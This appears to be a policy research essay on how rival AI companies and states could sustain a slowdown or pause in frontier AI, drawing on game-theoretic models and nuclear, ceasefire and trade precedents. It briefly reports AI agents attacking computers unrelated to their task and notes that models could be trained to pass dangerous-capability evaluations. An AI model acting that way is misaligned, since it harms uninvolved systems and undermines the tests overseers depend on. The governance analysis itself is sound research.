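*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a companion paper about companies, finds that one company's restraint achieves little. In its model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize but takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. When the companies race, they get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that serves them best, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

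When one of the three companies slows slightly, the others slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what a company keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan took the 18 months as an input and adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies would choose that speed. More importantly, each company sets its pace only once, so none can threaten to speed up if the others do, and the model cannot represent conditional restraint.

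*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge grows steadily, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, it no longer makes sense for both to race at full speed, and mutual restraint can last. In between, either outcome is possible, much as in an assurance game.

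Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals can't see a firm's newest models until it releases them. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Pacing can survive any delay when the risk is high, and fails at any delay when the risk is low. Checking unreleased models as well as released ones would therefore matter most in the middle range.

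Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the loss from catastrophe, *C*, on the same scale.

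A simplified version with two equal states shows why *C* matters. Suppose that if both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first but runs the 15% risk, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If the other state pauses, then, pausing is better when *C* is above about 2.3. But if the other state races, a state that pauses gives up its chance of winning without removing the danger, so each will pause only if it expects the other to.

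Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. In their full model, if the cost is higher still, both states pause regardless of what the other does. If it is low, they race, especially when they are equals, and in some cases the leader pauses while the state behind tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys and expert statements as signs that people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI. But public concern is only indirect evidence of what two governments believe, and the model leaves out verification.

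| Model | Main result | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gan, two countries | A pause holds while enough monitoring is affordable | Computing power keeps growing, and a temporary lead is valuable |
| Gan, three companies | Rivals slow only partly when one company does | Each company sets its pace once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms can pace themselves if disaster is likely enough | Firms can respond to each other, and a disaster ruins both |
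| Roussel and colleagues | States may pause out of self-interest | A catastrophe can cost far more than winning is worth |

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous it is for one country to race alone. In Gan's model of two countries, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 10% to 20% if one country cheats, so cheating is worth more than complying. By the same formula, complying would be worth more if the chance rose above 34%, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. Each country would then need monitoring mainly to be sure that the other had stopped. Two governments that read the evidence on AI risk differently could therefore disagree about which game they are in.

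### Defining a pause by breakout time

A pause also needs a rule about which models are allowed. Negotiators designed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile to keep that time at a year or more. A proposal published in September 2026 would define an AI pause the same way. It would allow models only up to the level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, such as a system that could help someone create a new pandemic virus or improve itself without human help.

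The margin is this wide because AI speeds up its own development. A model that is harmless today may be too advanced to permit if a cheat could use it to build a dangerous one in four months. The proposal's target is a margin of two to three years, in the hope that the actual margin will be at least one year.

The parties could lengthen the breakout time by allowing fewer chips, permitting only weaker models, or deleting the most advanced ones. They could also trade one limit against another, keeping a stronger model in return for a lower limit on chips. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the parties would tighten the limits again. Adjusting the limits in this way would address the weakness Gan identified in a fixed limit, because the parties would have to respond whenever growing computing power shortened the breakout time.

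Breakout time is much harder to estimate for AI than for uranium. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium, count the centrifuges and calculate how long enrichment would take. Estimating it for AI would require forecasting how fast a secret team could make discoveries. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If forecasts of breakout time were equally uncertain, the breakout time under a pause might be three years at the slowest estimate but only about 14 months at the fastest.

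An adjustable limit would also give the parties more to argue about. A company that had complied fully could be ordered to delete its best model because of a leak elsewhere, and a government that suspected the forecast served its rival might refuse to enforce the order. The Iran deal failed even with a clear, measurable breakout time. The United States withdrew in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

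## Which findings carry over to AI

The Iran deal is one of many nuclear precedents that writers on AI have used. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in these precedents and sets out the objections to applying them to AI. Critics say that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies do much of the development, people disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes fast. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can copy them, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent to this.

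Hatz defends a limited use of the nuclear analogy, since nuclear history supplies concepts and warnings, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the precedents, but a negotiator still needs to know which ones to rely on. The objections to the analogy also affect some lessons more than others. For example, the difficulty of detecting software weakens a lesson about inspections but has little bearing on whether vague wording causes quarrels. It is more useful to ask whether AI development meets the conditions that made each finding true in its original setting. The same test works for findings about ceasefires and cartels, which resemble AI even less.

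In the table, "fully" means that the finding applies to AI, which can be bad news for a slowdown.

| Finding | Condition that made it true | Companies in one country | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection must outrun the gain from cheating | A violator can gain a lead before others respond | Fully | Fully |
| Written compliance mechanisms outlast bare pledges | Monitors can see the forbidden act | Partly | Partly, and less than for companies |
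| Regular talks repair disputed breaches | The parties can undo a breach and want to | Partly | Partly |
| Central control of the restrained act helps | Subordinates cannot commit the act alone | Fully for large training runs, not at all for small experiments | Partly, until each government controls its companies |
| More outside parties raise the risk | Outsiders can reduce what insiders gain from restraint | Fully | Partly |
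| Unclear triggers cause false alarms or excuses | Each side judges ambiguous evidence for itself | Partly, if an auditor decides | Fully |

### Whether both sides want a slowdown

These findings help little unless each party would rather everyone slow down than everyone race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which this is not true at first. In any single round, two players earn 2 each if both develop AI unsafely, but only 1 each if both develop it safely. This is deadlock, which the Reagan administration also seems to have faced over nuclear testing.

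Unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect a payoff of 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is that risk. Mutual safety is better only if *p* is above about 13%. With these payoffs, a company that estimated the risk at 5% would have no reason to sign a pact, however good the monitoring was.

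China may also refuse because a deal could keep it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept such a deal, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "throttling" and to give it up in exchange for mutual pacing. In a nuclear precedent, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and one of the works in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. In Gan's example, a pact lasts almost 19 months if the two countries would have equal shares of control after a race, but less than three months if the leader's share would be 60%, because the follower then gains less from the pact and more from breaking it.

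### Detection and written mechanisms

The repeated-game models imply that a violation must be detected before its gains become decisive. This requirement applies wherever cheating can produce a lead, as it certainly can in AI development. But companies in one country have a better chance of meeting it than two rival states do. A government can order companies to admit inspectors, and Amodei points out that banking supervisors sometimes already work alongside a bank's own staff. The government can also close a violator's data centre, so the other companies don't have to rely on their own ability to catch up. Washington and Beijing have no authority above them that could do this.

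The best evidence for written mechanisms comes from civil wars, where ceasefires with them were about half as likely to end in a given month as bare promises to stop fighting. Shelling and troop movements leave traces that monitors can find, but software changes are harder to detect. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* explains that if a permitted weapon and a forbidden one differ only in their software, a state can install the forbidden version after inspectors leave. Continuous monitoring would catch the change, but monitors might also mistake a routine update on the eve of a conflict for a violation.

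Large training runs are easier to monitor than finished models because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Written mechanisms should therefore work better for limits on training than for limits on what a finished model may do.

Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that an arms control agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and that fear of rivals responding in kind matters more. This fits the ceasefire studies, in which the useful feature was a means of checking compliance. Companies could sign legally binding contracts, but these may add less than they seem to. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett note that courts often can't make a company carry out such a contract, so a developer could break it and pay the penalty. If releasing a model on time were worth $2 billion to the developer, a $500 million penalty would not make it wait.

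### Talks and control

The sugar refiners could settle a dispute by withdrawing a discount, and the United States and China could settle theirs by suspending a tariff. Some breaches of an AI pact, such as a late safety report or a refused inspection, would be just as easy to repair, but others would be permanent. Nobody can recall published weights, and a team that deleted a forbidden model would still remember how they had trained it. Talks are therefore most useful for disputes that arise before a training run is finished.

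Meetings also have to be frequent. The Mechanism in Lebanon met about once a month. If a rival could catch up in four or five months, waiting a month for a meeting would use up much of the time available to respond. American companies would need a regulator or a shared auditor to host their meetings because of antitrust law. The two governments don't face that restriction, and their trade officials are already used to settling disputes this way.

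Morrow's evidence on central control carries over well to large training runs. Commanders decided whether to issue gas, and a company's executives decide who gets thousands of chips, so an engineer could not quietly take them for three months. Small experiments are harder to control centrally, as rifles were, because a few researchers with a handful of chips can run one without permission. AI agents can also commit violations that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's did when they attacked computers unrelated to their task. Morrow's findings imply that rivals would respond to such a violation at least as strongly as to a deliberate one.

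Control is weaker at the level of states. If the US government promised China a slowdown today, it would be making that promise on behalf of private companies that no American law requires to slow down. Lebanon made a similar promise about Hezbollah and couldn't keep it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement. The US government could then enforce a limit at home before promising one abroad.

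### Outsiders and spoilers

The evidence that outsiders endanger an agreement is mixed. Ceasefires ended sooner in civil wars with more armed groups, but Park found no clear effect when an agreement left a group out. Outsiders should matter most when their activity makes restraint less worthwhile for the parties, as Chinese developers' work would in any pact limited to American companies. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, put its V4 model three to six months behind the best in the world, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A six-month pause by American companies alone could erase their whole lead. A pact that included China would leave out only developers further behind, so outsiders should threaten it less.

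A leader that slows down loses less of its lead if its rivals copy its work. Lifland and colleagues point out that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. In Gan's simulation, this effect was not enough to make every kind of domestic slowdown safe. A rule that capped the leader's monthly risk reduced the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the other country kept racing, the chance that either would cause one rose from 80% to 97%. The cap slowed the leader mostly at the end, when both countries had very capable systems and the follower could catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period and doing more safety research reduced the combined risk to 41%. The simulation's inputs are invented, but its results suggest that a country acting alone should slow down early.

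A company that stays outside a pact in order to win customers is a competitor, and becomes a spoiler only if it tries to make the pact fail. The same distinction applies to a company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lamberth and Scharre report that open versions of two OpenAI systems, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Whatever the motive, such a release weakens limits on chips, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

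Leaks are better suited to deliberately sabotaging mutual restraint. In 2023, someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model online, although Meta had tried to restrict access. An employee who opposed a slowdown could do the same with a more dangerous model, and rivals would have to decide whether the company had been careless or had arranged the leak.

Factions inside a government could also wreck a pact. Soviet generals pressed for new nuclear tests in 1961, and officials writing export rules have repeatedly unsettled the trade truce, though not necessarily on purpose. An American official who opposed a slowdown might leak an ambiguous satellite photograph of a Chinese data centre to a newspaper a week before talks on renewing the pact. Kydd and Walter's model suggests that the leak would do the most damage if Beijing believed the White House could have stopped it.

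### Unclear triggers

In the Russian missile moratorium and the Lebanese ceasefire, each side decided for itself whether the other's conduct released it. The evidence that this shortens agreements comes from a few cases and has not been tested well statistically, and the trade truce has survived despite vague terms. But the parties to an AI agreement would certainly have to decide for themselves too, since careful analysts can't agree on how fast one company is advancing even with access to its records.

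Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. This would favour simple rules such as "no gas". A ban on "AI" would not be simple, because people disagree about what the term covers. A limit on the computing power used for training is much clearer, but developers can improve their models without exceeding it.

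Companies in one country could let an auditor or a court decide whether one of them had broken the rule. Companies would then no longer judge their own cases, though the rule itself would be no clearer. The United States and China, however, have no judge they both accept.

### One decisive breakout

All the findings about reciprocity assume that the parties will meet again. If a single breakout gave one country lasting control over the others, they could not punish it afterwards. Tariffs and price wars would then be poor guides to AI, because nobody ever won a trade dispute so completely that the other side could not respond. Gan's model of two countries treats a breakout as final if the other country doesn't respond in time.

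One reply is Schelling's advice to divide the stakes into small steps. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* applies it to new model releases. Each company would wait two weeks longer than usual before its next frontier release, then add another two weeks after each one, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. No company would give up much at any step, and if one broke the agreement, the others could shorten their intervals again.

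Suppose a company now releases a model every six weeks. If it breaks the agreement at the first step, it gains two weeks. Once the interval has reached 24 weeks, a company that goes back to six gains 18 weeks on a single release. Small steps therefore keep the gain from cheating low only at the start. Reaching 24 weeks in two-week steps would require nine releases over 144 weeks, almost three years. A ceiling of 12 weeks would take only 30 weeks to reach and would limit the gain to six weeks, but it would slow releases much less.

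The steps may also differ in value. In Schelling's example, the last thousand dollars to the Red Cross is worth the same as the first. In AI, the improvement that lets a system take over its own development could be worth more than all the earlier ones together. A two-week lead might be decisive close to that point, but well before it, the lead would mean little because rivals could copy the new model or build their own.

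Whether a pact can form, and how long it can last, depends heavily on how long a lead must be to become decisive. Gan estimates this for two countries with equally capable AI. If a six-month lead is decisive, they can never form a pact at the assumed cost of monitoring. If the lead must be 12 months, a pact can last just over a year, and if it must be 18, almost two years. Nobody knows which figure is closest to the truth.

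The objection is weaker for companies in one country, because a government that learned of a breakout could seize the model or cut off the company's electricity. Between states, the objection defeats any pact that begins when one small step could already give a rival control. For pacts that begin earlier, small steps are a good answer, provided they get smaller as AI becomes more dangerous. Negotiators could size each step by how much it shortens the breakout time, though this is harder to measure than weeks.

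### Pausing after a failed evaluation

Alaga and Schuett propose that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company should stop training and deploying it and similar models, and the other leading companies should be notified and do the same. They would all resume once they had met a safety threshold. This could work through public pressure, a contract among the companies, separate contracts with a shared auditor, or a law. Alaga and Schuett find the auditor option particularly promising, and think the law should eventually require such pauses.

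A shared auditor is consistent with several of the findings because it gives every company the same information, can settle disputes and spares competitors from negotiating directly. However, the proposal doesn't specify which capabilities are dangerous enough, which models count as similar or how safe a model must be before work resumes. Companies could exploit these gaps. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a trailing company might want a pause to catch up.

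Honest errors would be a problem too. Suppose an auditor tests five companies four times a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model. If one failure triggers a pause, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 64%. Requiring a second failure on an independent test would lower that to about 5%. But if each test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, both tests would catch it only 81% of the time. Developers could also train a model to pass the tests, so the auditor would have to keep some of them secret.

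In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought fears that China would catch up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies were behind and short of advanced chips. With a gap of three to six months, that argument holds only for short pauses. This design fits the findings best when the companies are all in one country, especially if a law rather than a contract requires the pause.

### Longer gaps between releases

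The plan to lengthen release intervals does well on detection and control. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, and its executives decide the date. A company that releases too early can also make up for it by delaying its next model. The rule is fairly clear, although companies would argue about whether a new version was a frontier release or a minor update.

The plan is shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. Like any pact that covers only releases, it leaves unreleased models unrestricted, so it might last for years without slowing the most dangerous work. American companies that agreed on release dates among themselves would also risk an antitrust case. The plan is more useful as a first step between the United States and China, since neither would have to admit inspectors. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that Chinese companies might accept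 it because a delay of a few weeks is small compared with the gap they already have to close.

### Pledges by employees

Researchers could also act without their employers. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a few months if enough colleagues at the leading companies made the same promise. Nobody would have to stop until enough people had signed, which protects the first signatories. A website could publish running totals without naming the signatories.

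This design does worst on central control. Hundreds of people would each have to keep their word, and it would be hard to tell whether they had. Someone who moved to safety research might still make the models more capable, because some methods improve both safety and capability. Participants could also face serious personal consequences. Foreign employees who lost their jobs might have only 60 days to find another employer to sponsor their visas, and researchers in China might face worse.

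A pledge that takes effect at a set number of signatures could also produce a lopsided pause. If the threshold were 1,000 and 700 signatures came from the most safety-minded company, that company would nearly stop while its rivals lost few people. Requiring a minimum share of researchers at every company could avoid this, but then one company with few signatories could prevent the pledge from taking effect. Employees will have less influence as AI systems take over more of the research. The pledge could draw attention to the risks, but it is unlikely to sustain a slowdown.

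### Agreements with stated exits

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how states should end a limit on the computing power used for training. In Finke's example, the NATO countries and China sign a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out what conditions would make it safe to relax the limit. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

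A five-year end date is much clearer than a judgement that AI has become safe, but it also gives developers a date to prepare for. They could stockpile chips and plan large training runs for the day after. The agreement also postpones its hardest question. Park found that ceasefires with plans for further talks tended to fail sooner, perhaps because they left more of the dispute unresolved. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty, so they offer no ready model.

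Finke also considers relaxing the limit if AI causes no serious incidents, but warns that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one deliberately. Such a rule would give spoilers a reason to do harm even when both governments were complying.

The early-exit clause also has an unclear trigger, because the state that wants to leave decides which events count as extraordinary. North Korea used such a clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that it has left. Finke includes the clause mainly because a state outside the agreement might build frontier AI, and would omit it if no outside state could.

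The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have some time to respond if an outsider began building one. The notice would also help them if a member left. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and the United States needed almost eight months to resume its own atmospheric tests.
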